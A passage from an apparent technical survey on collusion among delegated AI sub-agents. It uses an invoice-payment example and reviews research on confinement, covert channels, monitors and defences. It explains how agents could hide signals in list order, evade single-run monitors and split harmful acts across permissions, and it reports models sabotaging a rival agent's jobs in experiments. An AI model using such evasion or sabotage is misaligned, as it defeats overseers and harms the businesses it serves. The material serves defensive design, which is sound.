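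Under Lampson's rules for confinement, a program must keep nothing from one call to the next, which rules out a sub-agent with lasting memory. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but Lampson considers this impractical and instead lets it call only programs that are trusted or themselves confined. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes masking, which means that the caller determines everything the program puts into them. If the orchestrator always sorted the list alphabetically, the order would no longer carry a message.

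Lampson argues that a supervisor can be trusted to enforce confinement if its designers list every channel and block each one, though he offers a plausibility argument rather than a proof. He also warns that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggests limiting the capacity of covert channels where blocking them would take too many resources.

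For delegation chains, the note shows that controlling access to data does not control where the data goes next. It does not show that two confined agents are harmless, since the Payers can still spend $6,000 without exchanging any information.

### Agents that act for each other

A second line of research examines how access rights spread. A capability is an unforgeable reference that lets its holder use an object, and capability tokens derive from this idea. In 1997, Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten argued that if two programs can pass each other references to objects, they can share their capabilities without the system mediating. They considered this a fundamental flaw of simple capability systems.

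Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, quote that passage to correct it. Programs can share capabilities if they have a suitable channel, but a system can withhold the channel. In the object-capability systems they favour, Alice can pass a capability to Bob only if she already has a capability to send messages to Bob. If nothing connects one group of programs to another, no program in either group can create the first connection. These systems also distinguish capabilities from ordinary data, so permission to exchange data doesn't automatically include permission to exchange capabilities.

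Signed tokens do not have this protection by default. Miller and colleagues point out that the holder of a certificate in SPKI, an earlier standard for signed certificates, may give a copy to anyone. Agents can likewise share any delegation token that works for whoever presents it, because they can send the token as text. A designer can prevent this by tying each token to its holder, so that a copy is useless to another agent.

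But the holder can still use the token on another agent's behalf. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can cause, including through others. Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice acts as Bob's proxy by reading the file and sending him the text, Bob gains authority to read it although nobody changed his permissions.

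The Reader can act as the Mailer's proxy in the same way. The Mailer never presents a token for the ledger, so the verifier has no request from the Mailer to refuse.

Miller and Shapiro conclude that an analysis of only which programs have access to which others can give a reliable "no" or a "maybe". If there is no path from the ledger to the Mailer, the answer is "no". If there is a path, the answer depends on how the programs along it behave. For instance, a small trusted program could let whole numbers through in one direction and block everything else, which would justify a narrower bound.

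This gives the designer of a delegation chain only limited reassurance, for two reasons. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude covert channels, so a "no" from their analysis doesn't rule out the hidden signals that Lampson describes. The results also concern the spread of access, and the payment can be redirected without any access spreading. The Editor and Payer 1 each use their own permission, and neither needs new access because the supplier record already connects their work.

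### When one run is not enough evidence

Even a monitor with a complete record of the run could not find anything wrong with the order of the invoice list, because any order is acceptable by itself. Detecting a problem would require knowing whether the order depended on other entries in the ledger, and a single run cannot show that.

Most security rules can be checked against each run on its own. A rule that instead applies to sets of runs is called a hyperproperty. Pandey and colleagues show that some limits on how an agent may use information are hyperproperties. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose it offers slot 10 if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if the same period is a confidential interview. Both slots are free, but comparing the two offers shows that the reason influenced the choice.

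They state the rule for two runs $a$ and $b$ as follows:

$$\text{low}(a) = \text{low}(b) \ \text{ and } \ D(\text{hi}(a)) = D(\text{hi}(b)) \ \Rightarrow \ \alpha(\text{obs}(a)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(b))$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive input, $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive context, and $D$ selects the part of that context the agent may use. The agent's disclosure is $\text{obs}$, and $\alpha$ keeps the aspects of it that matter to the policy. So if the task and the permitted information are the same in both runs, the disclosure must be the same.

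Ordinary monitors cannot enforce this rule because they see only one run at a time. With only one run, $a$ and $b$ are the same, so the rule is always satisfied. If such a monitor never raises a false alarm, it can never flag a run and so misses every violation, whatever model or method it uses. The designer has to accept false alarms, compare runs as the agents work, or compare samples of runs afterwards.

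This conclusion is stronger than the one about a verifier without memory, but it covers fewer cases. It doesn't apply to the overspend, which a running total is enough to catch, or to the redirected payment, which someone can recognize as wrong from a single run once they learn who owns the account.

Pandey and colleagues then tested nine language models as judges of the scheduling example, with ten scenarios and three repetitions of each:

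| What the judge saw | Result |
|---|---|
| The violating runs, one action at a time | Eight models never blocked anything, and the ninth did so in 3 of 30 trials |
| An openly forbidden action, forwarding material to an outsider | All nine blocked it in 30 of 30 trials |
| Both runs together | Eight flagged the pair in 30 of 30 trials, and the ninth in 17 of 30 |

The forbidden action is a useful control because it shows that the judges were not approving everything. Kimi-K2.6, the model that blocked 3 trials, also blocked 1 of 30 harmless ones, so those 3 blocks are weak evidence that it detected anything. The results for pairs are less informative than they look, because there is no matching count for harmless pairs to show how many false alarms the comparison would raise. The experimenters also supplied both runs, whereas a company would have to produce the second one itself by repeating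 the task with different hidden data.

Such comparisons can also mislead. In a separate audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an initial analysis reported a leak, but only because the software counted a word whose phrasing happened to differ between conditions. The model showed no dependence on the hidden reason in 80 trials. Language models also vary their output at random, so telling a leak from chance takes many runs with a real agent.

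None of the cases in *Local Allow, Global Deny* involves several agents. The two scheduling runs are two versions of one agent's work, the nine judges worked separately, and the agent that failed in 22 of 60 runs acted alone. The theorem doesn't depend on who performs the actions, so it would also apply to a run with six sub-agents, but the experiments are not evidence about how colluding agents behave. Zhang and colleagues used several agents but assigned the pieces themselves, and Kanchi's two agents were rivals. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviews 116 papers, lists collusion among the topics that researchers have severely neglected.

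### Would stronger cryptography help?

If nobody could forge a signature, steal a key or use another agent's token, the verifier would know for certain which agent sent each request and what scope it held. But the identities and scopes are also genuine in the colluding run, where the orchestrator did grant the Editor permission to change bank details. Better signatures make the token $t$ more reliable, but $V(t, r)$ still depends only on $t$ and $r$.

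*Delegation Without Trust* requires every agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human's grant. Colluding agents can meet this requirement because their grants are genuine.

Signing the purpose, as AIP does, doesn't solve the problem either. A valid signature on "Pay invoices due today" proves that the orchestrator wrote those words, but not that Payer 1 is acting for that reason or that the money will reach the supplier.

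Checking the signed rules more often has the same limitation. Zou and colleagues note that AIP's verifier rechecks the rules at every step of the chain. This catches only an agent that exceeds a limit, and neither the Editor nor Payer 1 does.

Cryptography can help when it gives the verifier new information. The supplier's bank could sign a statement that account X belongs to the supplier, and the supplier file could reject any change without one. The thieves would then have to deceive the bank as well, and the honest and colluding runs would no longer look the same. The bank provides the useful information, and the signature only lets the verifier rely on it. No outside party could supply a similar statement about the order of an invoice list, because only the agents that share the code know that the order means anything.

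## Working out what sub-agents can do together

A verifier that checks one request at a time can't stop a joint act whose requests all look normal. But a designer who can see every grant can work out in advance which groups of sub-agents could carry one out. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the joint acts that would do serious harm.
2. Write down the set of permissions that each act requires.
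3. For each group of sub-agents, take the union of the members' permissions.
4. Find the smallest group whose union contains the whole set.
5. If the act requires the members to exchange information, check whether they can.

No algorithm can do step 1. Someone who knows the business has to list the acts, and the later steps won't reveal any they leave out.

In step 3, the designer should only need to count grants from outside a colluding group, even if sub-agents can also delegate to each other. *GUARDTs* (2026), a design for controlling access to data copied across several computers, includes a proof that delegation within a colluding group gives the group no access beyond what outsiders granted. The same should hold for attenuated tokens that nobody can forge.

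For step 4, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient coalition as a group that can bring about an outcome but couldn't if any member left. The six sub-agents in the invoice example can form 63 groups, and 40 of these can carry out at least one of the three joint acts. Only five of the 40 are minimal, and the other 35 add unneeded members to one of those five.

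| Joint act | What it requires | Minimal coalitions | Agents needed | Must they exchange information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect a payment | Change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier | The Editor with any one Payer | 2 | No, because the supplier's record connects their work |
| Leak the ledger | Read the ledger and send email outside the company | The Reader and the Mailer | 2 | Yes |
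| Overspend | Pay out more than $5,000 in total | All three Payers | 3 | No |

The overspend doesn't quite fit the procedure. All three Payers hold the same permission, so the union of their permissions is no larger than Payer 1's alone. The designer has to add up the amounts instead and find the smallest number of Payers, $n$, for which $2{,}000n > 5{,}000$, which is 3. If no program tracks each Payer's total spending, one Payer is enough to overspend.

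These numbers count all the agents that take part, including any honest ones. The Payer in a redirected payment can be honest, and so can all three Payers in an overspend. So an attacker may not need to control both agents to carry out an act that takes two.

A designer can shorten the search in step 4 by testing all six sub-agents together first. According to *A Logic of Inability* (2026), if a group can't guarantee an outcome, no part of it can either. So if all six together lack a required permission, there is no need to search the smaller groups.

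### The separation-of-duties policy

Computer security has a standard version of this calculation. Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007), in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, write the general policy as

$$\text{ssod}\langle \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}, k \rangle, \qquad 1 < k \le n,$$

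where $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the permissions that a task requires and $k$ is the smallest number of parties that should be able to complete it. If $A(u)$ is the set of permissions that party $u$ holds, a system satisfies the policy when

$$A(u_1) \cup \dots \cup A(u_{k-1}) \not\supseteq \{p_1, \dots, p_n\}$$

for every choice of $k-1$ parties. In other words, no $k-1$ parties together hold all the permissions. If the smallest coalition has $m$ members, the policy holds exactly when $m \ge k$.

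Li and colleagues illustrate this with a purchase that has four steps: ordering the goods, recording the invoice, confirming delivery and authorizing payment. The company wants the whole purchase to require at least three people, and ordering and paying to require at least two. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorize payments, Bob can order goods and record invoices, and Carl can only order. The two-person rule holds because nobody can both order and pay. But Alice and Bob can complete the entire purchase together, which breaks the three-person rule.

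The invoice system satisfies the policy for redirected payments with $k = 2$, since no sub-agent can both change bank details and pay. But $k = 2$ only prevents one party from acting alone, and any further protection depends on two parties rarely conspiring. Li and colleagues quote Roger Needham's 1973 observation that, with a two-key mechanism, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". That is less reassuring for sub-agents, because a single poisoned document may deceive both key holders.

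Li and colleagues prove that checking such policies is coNP-complete in general. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof relates the check to the set covering problem, which asks whether a given number of sets from a collection can together cover a target set. Here each set is one party's permissions, and the target is the set of permissions for the task.

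However, the work grows exponentially only with $k$. For $k = 2$, a program only has to check each party once. With 1,000 agents, $k = 3$ means checking 499,500 pairs and $k = 4$ means checking about 166 million groups of three, which is still feasible for a computer. For a delegation chain with a few dozen agents and a small $k$, the computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. Getting a complete list of the permissions will usually be harder.

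### Permissions that lead to other permissions

Li and colleagues assume that holding some permissions never implies holding another. This assumption can fail even in the invoice example. If the company's bank accepts emailed payment instructions that include a code, and the code is written in the ledger, the Reader and the Mailer can move money together, although neither has permission to pay.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, deals with this by adding rules about which capabilities jointly produce others. In this case, the rule is

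$$\{\text{read ledger}, \text{send email}\} \rightarrow \{\text{pay}\}.$$

The closure of a set of capabilities is everything that follows from it under the rules. To compute it, a program adds the result of every rule whose conditions the set already meets and repeats this until nothing new appears. A coalition is unsafe if the closure of its joint capabilities contains a forbidden outcome. In step 3, the designer would therefore take the closure of the union instead of the union. This takes little computing time, because the work grows in proportion to the size of the list of rules.

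Spera also suggests listing all the minimal unsafe sets of capabilities in advance, so that a program can quickly check each new coalition against the list. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete. This appears to be wrong, because a program can decide it quickly by computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each member removed in turn. The main difficulty is that the list may be enormous.

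As evidence that such rules matter, Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 tool-using runs from two public benchmarks contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such steps are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't show how often they lead to harm, which the benchmarks were not designed to test. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

### Which agents count as separate parties

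The table of coalitions treats the six sub-agents as six parties. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that analysts should instead count trust domains, which are groups of components under common control. Two components belong to the same domain if, for example, the same administrator can change both. Adding a component doesn't create a separate party if someone already in the coalition can rewrite its rules, supply all its inputs or bypass it.

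Wu and colleagues work for a security company, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed. Their main case is a model of the company's own protocol, in which executing an action normally requires five trust domains. Replacing a certificate reduces this to three. Designers listing the ways to carry out an action should therefore include maintenance and recovery procedures, which may require fewer parties than the normal procedure.

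By this count, the invoice system is less well protected than the table suggests. The orchestrator writes the instructions for all six sub-agents, and its grant covers all four tools. An attacker who controls it can redirect a payment or leak the ledger without any sub-agent's cooperation, so the smallest coalition for either act is one. The table's numbers are correct only if the orchestrator stays honest, so it makes sense to calculate them both with and without the orchestrator as a possible coalition member.

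Chen and colleagues have applied this kind of count to real products. They examined 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode), using source code and experiments in simulated environments. They worked out which of 599 outcomes each configuration could bring about and how many parties each outcome required. The outcomes included reading a credentials file and deleting a file outside the workspace.

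Codex could achieve all 599 outcomes in full-access mode and 597 in its two more cautious modes, so the permission setting made almost no difference to what the system could do. But in the cautious modes, 279 of the outcomes required both the assistant and a reviewer, whereas with full access the assistant could achieve every outcome alone. In Gemini CLI's default mode, adding a model as a reviewer raised the average number of parties per outcome from 1.857 to 2.837 but did not change which outcomes were possible.

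These results show that the calculation is practical for existing systems, but not that a reviewer would resist a coalition. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate party, however independent or careful it is, so a reviewing model that approves whatever the assistant asks for raises the number without adding much protection. They also point out that people approve most of the permission prompts they receive.

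If the analyst overlooks a way to achieve an outcome, fewer agents may be needed than the analysis found. A result of two should therefore be read as "at most two agents are needed", not "at least two".

### The influence graph

The procedure's last step is to check whether the members can exchange information. A list of the messages that agents may send each other isn't enough, because the Reader could write ledger entries to a file that the Mailer later opens. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, traces leaks through database queries, tool arguments and stored memory as well as messages.

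*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, which Christophe Parisel published in July 2026, turns this check into a graph. Two agents "meet" in either of these cases:

- One agent can write to a resource that the other can read. The meeting has a direction, from the writer to the reader.
- The agents can communicate directly. This counts in both directions, since even an agent that only receives tasks can influence the sender through the results it returns.

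A large organisation would have many such meetings, most of them harmless. Parisel keeps those in which the two agents' powers lie far apart in the organisation. To measure this, the designer arranges the organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole enterprise at the top and divisions, departments and individual resources below it. For actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources, the distance is

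$$d(a,b) = \max(F_a, F_b) \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)},$$

where $D$ is the depth of the lowest unit that contains both resources and $F$ is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive each resource is. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero.

In Parisel's example, Finance has a feed of market rates and Engineering has a key for signing software. The lowest unit that contains both is Operations, at depth 1, and both resources have a multiplier of 1.75. The distance is therefore

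$$d = 1.75 \times 2^{-3} = 0.21875.$$

With the same multiplier, two resources in different parts of Finance would be about 0.055 apart, and a resource in Operations would be 0.875 from one in the Corporate division. Each additional level that two resources share divides the distance by four. The sensitivity multiplier can at most double the distance, so position in the tree always matters more than sensitivity.

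For agents that interact through a shared resource, the influence of $U$ on $V$ is the largest distance between anything $U$ may write and anything $V$ may read. For agents that communicate directly, it is the largest distance between any action of one and any action of the other. The graph has an arrow from $U$ to $V$ if this influence is at least a threshold $\theta$. An agent can also influence others through a sequence of arrows.

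### Parisel's three conditions for collusion

The collusion test looks for two distinct agents $U$ and $V$ that meet at least one of three conditions:

- *Authorization composition:* $U$ can approve or enable $V$'s access to a resource, and $U$ can influence $V$.
- *Decision manipulation:* $U$ can approve or enable $V$'s access to a resource, and $V$ can influence $U$.
- *Cross-domain exposure:* $U$ can influence $V$, and the two agents' reach covers two areas that company policy requires to be separate. An agent's reach includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence.

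Parisel applies the test to an invented company with ten agents, using a threshold of 0.21875. The test flags two pairs. In one, an agent controls a queue of signing authorizations, and the agent that reads the queue can also access the list of software to be released. In the other, an agent that seeks access to a release supplies the evidence another agent uses to make its decision.

The example also limits each agent, so that no two actions within its reach may be more than 0.5 apart. All four agents in the flagged pairs stay within this limit, while two agents outside those pairs exceed it. The collusion test can therefore find problems that a limit on each agent would miss. Parisel designed the example to separate these cases, so it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

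The invoice example shows how much the result depends on the threshold. Suppose the company keeps supplier records and payments in different parts of Finance and declares that the two must be separate. The Editor writes a supplier's record and Payer 1 reads it, so the agents meet. But the measure is designed to give actions within the same department a short distance, and even with the highest multiplier, theirs is at most $2/32 = 0.0625$. With a threshold of 0.21875, there is no arrow between them, so the test doesn't flag the pair because of this meeting, even though together they can redirect a payment.

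Setting the threshold to zero would add the missing arrow, along with one for every other meeting in the company. Including the orchestrator can have a similar effect even at the original threshold. The orchestrator communicates with all six sub-agents, and its grant includes sending email. If the email service belongs to the Corporate division, it is at least 0.5 away from everything in Finance, so the graph has arrows in both directions between the orchestrator and each sub-agent. Every agent can then influence every other agent, and the test flags every pair, including the Reader and Payer 1.

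Parisel leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation and recommends recording the reasons. That is reasonable, but two companies with identical agents and permissions can then get different answers. The test also depends on somebody entering the resources, permissions, channels and approval powers correctly. If an agent has an unlisted channel, a dangerous pair may look unconnected.

The test can't detect the overspend because its model doesn't include amounts to add up. Parisel lists financial loss among the risks that would require an extension, and leaves measuring the precision of the results to future work. Without a field test, nobody knows how many flagged pairs in a real company would deserve attention. The test covers only what agents could do, so a flag is only a reason to review the grants.

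The smallest-coalition calculation seems more useful for a system as small as the invoice example, because it identifies the groups that can carry out each act and doesn't need a threshold. The influence graph is more likely to be worth the effort in a large organisation, where nobody could list every joint act and a rough screen might reveal combinations that nobody had considered.

### Agents created during the task

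Both methods start from a list of agents and grants, which can be out of date minutes later if the orchestrator creates more sub-agents.

Suppose it adds a fourth Payer with another $2,000 limit. An overspend still takes three Payers, but there are now four possible groups of three instead of one. A redirected payment still takes two agents, but four pairs can now do it instead of three. Chen and colleagues call this authority replication, because the new agent has the same authority as an existing one, so the number of agents that must collude doesn't rise. They found it in Codex, where sub-agents inherit the main assistant's permissions.

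The orchestrator could also create a sub-agent with permission to both edit suppliers and pay them. Attenuation allows this because the orchestrator holds both permissions. The smallest coalition that can redirect a payment then falls from two sub-agents to one, but the company's 9 a.m. analysis still gives two.

Even repeated checks of current permissions can miss a conflict created by a change of roles. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorize payments. He can now approve payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, the Editor could change a supplier's bank details at 9:10, give up its grant and receive a Payer's grant at 9:15. Every check would pass. To catch this, the system has to record who did what on each task, or close any unfinished task before someone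 who worked on it changes roles.

Removing an agent doesn't necessarily end its part in a coalition either. Lahjouji and Colaco note that data an agent stores in memory during one session can reappear in a later one. If the Reader and the Mailer share memory, the Reader can leave ledger entries there for a Mailer that the orchestrator hasn't created yet.

One remedy is to repeat the calculation before every new grant takes effect. Li and colleagues describe this approach for ordinary access control, where the system works out what permissions a change would produce and makes the change only if they satisfy the policy. Parisel likewise repeats the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval powers change. But this requires a program that receives every grant before anyone can use it. A central service that signs all the tokens, like the one in SentinelAgent, could run the check. In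 AIP, the orchestrator adds a delegation block on its own, so there is no obvious point at which to run the check.

The alternative is to analyse every set of agents that the orchestrator is allowed to create. Chen and colleagues do this by calculating the smallest coalition over all the states that a configuration permits. They prove that a finite number of states is enough to get the exact result, even with no limit on the number of agents, provided that the agents fall into a finite number of classes by authority. In the invoice example, the authority block permits a sub-agent with all four tools, so the smallest coalition is one agent, both for redirecting a payment and for leaking the ledger. This result is more pessimistic than the table's, but it remains valid when the orchestrator creates new agents, as long as nobody changes the configuration.

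## Limiting joint authority before work begins

A designer who knows which small groups of sub-agents could redirect a payment, leak the ledger or overspend can take several measures to make those acts harder before the agents start work. Each measure addresses only some joint acts, and most also hinder honest work.

### Narrower and shorter grants

The simplest measure is to grant less authority. The company could create the Editor only when a supplier has asked to change banks, and let it edit only that supplier's record. The Editor and a Payer could then redirect only that supplier's payment.

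Shorter grants offer limited protection. An Editor whose grant lasts five minutes still has time to enter a false account number, and the number stays in the file after the grant expires. Delaying when the change takes effect works better. If new bank details apply only from the next day, today's payments go to the old account and somebody has time to check the new one. The drawback is that a supplier that really has closed its old account gets paid late.

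Narrow grants are also worth little if the orchestrator can issue wider ones. In AIP it can, which is why the worst case for the invoice system was a single sub-agent with all four tools. Muruaga takes this choice away from the agents. In *Bounded Agents*, a scope is $S = (R, A, D, X)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted resources, $A$ the permitted types of action, $D$ the permitted classes of data and $X$ the forbidden combinations of actions. The combination of two scopes, written $S_1 \sqcap S_2$, permits only what both permit and forbids every combination of actions that either forbids, so a sub-agent can't drop a prohibition that applied to its parent. When agent $p_{i-1}$ delegates to agent $p_i$, a program outside the models computes the new scope:

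$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

Here $S_{\text{role}}$ is the scope of the receiving agent's role. If the company fixes the roles and no role permits both editing and paying suppliers, the orchestrator can't create a sub-agent that does both, so redirecting a payment again requires two sub-agents. A compromised orchestrator could still create an Editor and a Payer and give them both dishonest instructions.

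### The objection that permissions cannot fit each task

Kanchi argues that real organisations can't fit permissions to tasks in this way. They grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but they reassign work hourly. For example, a service account for software releases can cancel any job in a project, while the agent that uses it may be responsible for only one release.

The discussion of scopes described an experiment with two rival agents and an incident queue. Another version of that experiment was built on this example. Each agent had to finish its own software release and was technically able to cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on beating its rival, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the rival's release, and whether the prompt stated what the agent would gain by interfering. Three models ran 52 times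 in each condition.

When the list of actions left out the rival's release, no agent interfered in any condition, although each still had the tool to do so. When the list included it and stated the gain, and agents were rewarded for beating the rival, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. Leaving such actions off the list therefore looks like an easy precaution, but it doesn't block interference, because an agent looking for a way to interfere can still use the tool.

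Designers can answer the objection by enforcing the assignment and leaving the permissions unchanged. A program keeps a table of which agent is responsible for which resource, refuses actions on anything else, and updates the table whenever the work changes hands. Kanchi tested this fixed-rule defence, which needed no extra model calls. The alternative, a model that judged each action, made 10 to 30 calls per run. In a constructed test, the model also blocked an action that would have helped the rival, because it judged the action by the names of the resources rather than by its effect.

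The objection also applies mainly to agents that work through a standing account. It has less force against delegation tokens, because an orchestrator writes a new token for each piece of work anyway, and *From Procedures to Permissions* trained a model to choose narrower scopes when it does so. But fitting grants to tasks doesn't stop agents whose assigned tasks are harmful in combination, and Kanchi leaves collusion to future work.

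### A balance that all the Payers share

To stop the overspend, the payment service can keep one balance for the whole task, filed under the authority block that all the sub-agents' tokens share. It subtracts each payment before making it and refuses any payment that would take the balance below zero. If Payer 1 pays $1,900 and Payer 2 pays $1,800, the balance falls to $1,300, so the service refuses Payer 3's request for $1,500, even though Payer 3's own limit is $2,000. A shared balance also lets any Payer settle an $1,800 invoice while enough money remains, which fixed shares of $1,666 would not allow.

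The service has to check the balance and subtract the payment in a single step. If two Payers each ask for $1,000 when $1,300 remains, and the service reads the balance for both before subtracting either amount, it will make both payments.

A budget that passes down a chain isn't enough. In Muruaga's design, a sub-agent inherits whatever its parent has already used:

$$\beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_i) \ge \beta_{\text{consumed}}(p_{i-1})$$

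This prevents a sub-agent from starting with a fresh budget. But the Payers are all children of the orchestrator, and the inequality doesn't count one Payer's spending against another's.

A shared balance makes every payment depend on one service, so the company gives up the offline checks that make AIP fast. If the service is unavailable, the Payers must stop or risk overspending. A dishonest Payer can also use up the balance on invoices that could have waited. The balance limits only the amount, so a coalition can still send $5,000 to the wrong account.

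### Bans on combinations of operations

A shared history can limit which types of action agents combine, just as a shared balance limits how much they spend. In Muruaga's design, $X$ lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. A gateway between the agents and their tools records which types the session has already used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair, whichever agent requests it.

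Muruaga proves that this works under three conditions: the list contains at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome, the gateway handles one action at a time, and the list doesn't change during the session. An outcome that needs both actions of a listed pair can't occur, because the first action is already in the history when the second arrives, so the gateway blocks the second. The proof doesn't depend on the number of agents, so it holds for a coalition, even though the threat model mainly covers one compromised agent at a time.

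Forbidding only pairs of actions leaves some longer routes open. An agent might read a confidential file, write its contents somewhere else, and send the copy through an internal channel that no forbidden pair covers. The gateway can therefore also forbid ordered sequences of three or more actions.

In the tests, the gateway's protection against data theft depended heavily on having a complete list. On InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks through planted text, all 544 attempts to steal data succeeded without the gateway and none succeeded with the complete list. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The benchmark also has 510 attacks that cause harm directly, and 60.4% of these still succeeded because a single permitted action was enough.

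In another test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into 609 runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task, and in the other 4, the list was missing a pair. The protection also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when nobody did. None of these tests involved agents that cooperated with each other.

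The invoice example is a hard case for such bans. Forbidding "edit suppliers" with "pay" would stop the redirected payment, but after one honest change of bank details it would also stop every other payment that hour. Forbidding "read ledger" with "send email" would stop the Mailer from sending anything, since the Reader always goes first. The design allows exceptions to forbidden pairs when the purpose declared at the start explicitly covers both actions. Here the purpose would have to cover both, so the exception would apply and remove the protection.

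The company could avoid this problem by running the edits and the payments as separate sessions, but then the gateway would have no common history to check, and Muruaga confirms that an attack split across sessions gets through. Alternatively, it could treat a payment to a supplier whose details have just changed as a separate type of action. Banning that type would affect only a few payments, which the company could send to a person. This seems the better choice, although the gateway would need access to the supplier file to recognise these payments.

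### Checking a secret that two agents assemble

Zhang and colleagues check the content that agents handle, which a ban on action types doesn't take into account. In their example, one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes to send it to someone. Neither fragment is the code, so checking each message separately reveals nothing to protect.

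Their system, FlowReview, handles the proposal in three steps:

- A program compares everything the agents have contributed with a register of protected items. Writing $R$ for this comparison and $\bot$ for "no match", $R(\{12\}) = R(\{34\}) = \bot$, but $R(\{12, 34\}) = 1234$.
- The system looks up whether the policy allows this code to go to this recipient for this agent. The permission belongs to the particular item, so another code of the same length may have a different one.
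- A gate that the models can't bypass compares the proposed action with the policy again, and either carries it out or blocks it.

The second step matters because a system could block every leak by blocking everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a trial as a success only if the prohibited use fails and a required, permitted use goes ahead. If $D$ is 1 when the prohibited use occurs and $A$ is 1 when the permitted one does, the score is

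$$C = (1 - D)A.$$

A reviewer that recognised only the kind of data, such as "access code", withheld most prohibited items, but it also withheld the permitted ones, so it never succeeded by this measure. With the gate and permissions for individual items, about 99% of trials succeeded.

Using software to assemble records also helped with legitimate tasks. A model that had to assemble the permitted record from fragments supplied it in 14 of 40 runs, while a program with the same fragments supplied it in all 40.

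This check could catch a leak if the Reader sent protected ledger entries to the Mailer in several harmless-looking messages. It can't detect a figure that the two agents have encoded in the order of an invoice list. When the register finds no match, the system lets the action proceed, and a stricter rule that blocked unrecognised content would also block permitted uses. Replacing literal matching with a decoder for altered text reduced prohibited sends in 22 of 40 comparisons but increased them in 8, since the decoder could miss plain copies.

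### Labels that follow the data

Another approach checks where a message's contents came from, regardless of what they are. Android phones had a similar problem years ago. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two colluding apps, one that can read a user's Gmail credentials and one that has internet access. The first passes the credentials to the second, which sends them out.

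Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a form of mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply to every agent and no agent can change them. Each tool has five labels. Three describe what the tool acts on (something local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute) and how sensitive the operation is. The other two describe whether the tool's output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases have similar labels.

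As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for every message, tool call and result. The labels stay on the tools, but the graph shows which later actions a tool's output could have influenced. Each rule specifies a path in the graph and how SEAgent should respond to it. In one example, a text message instructs the agent reading it to have the settings agent uninstall Slack. The settings agent has permission to remove apps, but SEAgent blocks its uninstall request because the graph links it to an untrusted message.

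A rule for the invoice system could forbid any path from the ledger to a tool that sends data outside the company. The rule doesn't depend on message content, so it would stop the Reader and the Mailer even if they used a code. But it would also block ordinary payment notices, because the names and amounts in them come from the ledger.

The company could have SEAgent ask a person each time, but one of SEAgent's answer options, "Always allow this pattern", creates a permanent exception for that path. If someone chooses it after ten harmless notices, the next email also goes through, even if it contains the ledger.

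SEAgent blocked all the attacks in its benchmarks and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected system. But Ji and colleagues assume that agents misbehave only when outside text prompts them to. The graph also contains only the messages SEAgent observes, and SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches. If the Reader and the Mailer communicate through an unrecorded channel, the graph has no path for the rule to match.

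Redirecting a payment may not leave a path in the graph either. If the Editor changes the account in the supplier file after the orchestrator has instructed Payer 1, the two agents don't need to exchange a message. The file connects their work, but the graph has no arrow from the tool that edits the file to the tool that uses it to make payments.

### Fewer channels between agents

If two agents need to exchange information to misuse their authority, the designer can try to prevent the exchange. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects several ways to do this from practice in markets and public procurement. A platform can replace free text with fixed message formats, give each agent only part of the information, withhold shared memory, or give agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't recognise each other.

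A form would block most ways of leaking the ledger. The Mailer would enter only an invoice number, and the mail service would fill in the supplier's address, the amount and the payment date from its own records. The Mailer could then no longer write to an outside address or include a page of the ledger. A dishonest supplier might still learn something from the order or timing of the notices, so the service could send them all at 10 a.m. in alphabetical order. With these limits, there is little reason to use a language model for the job, and it may be right not to use one.

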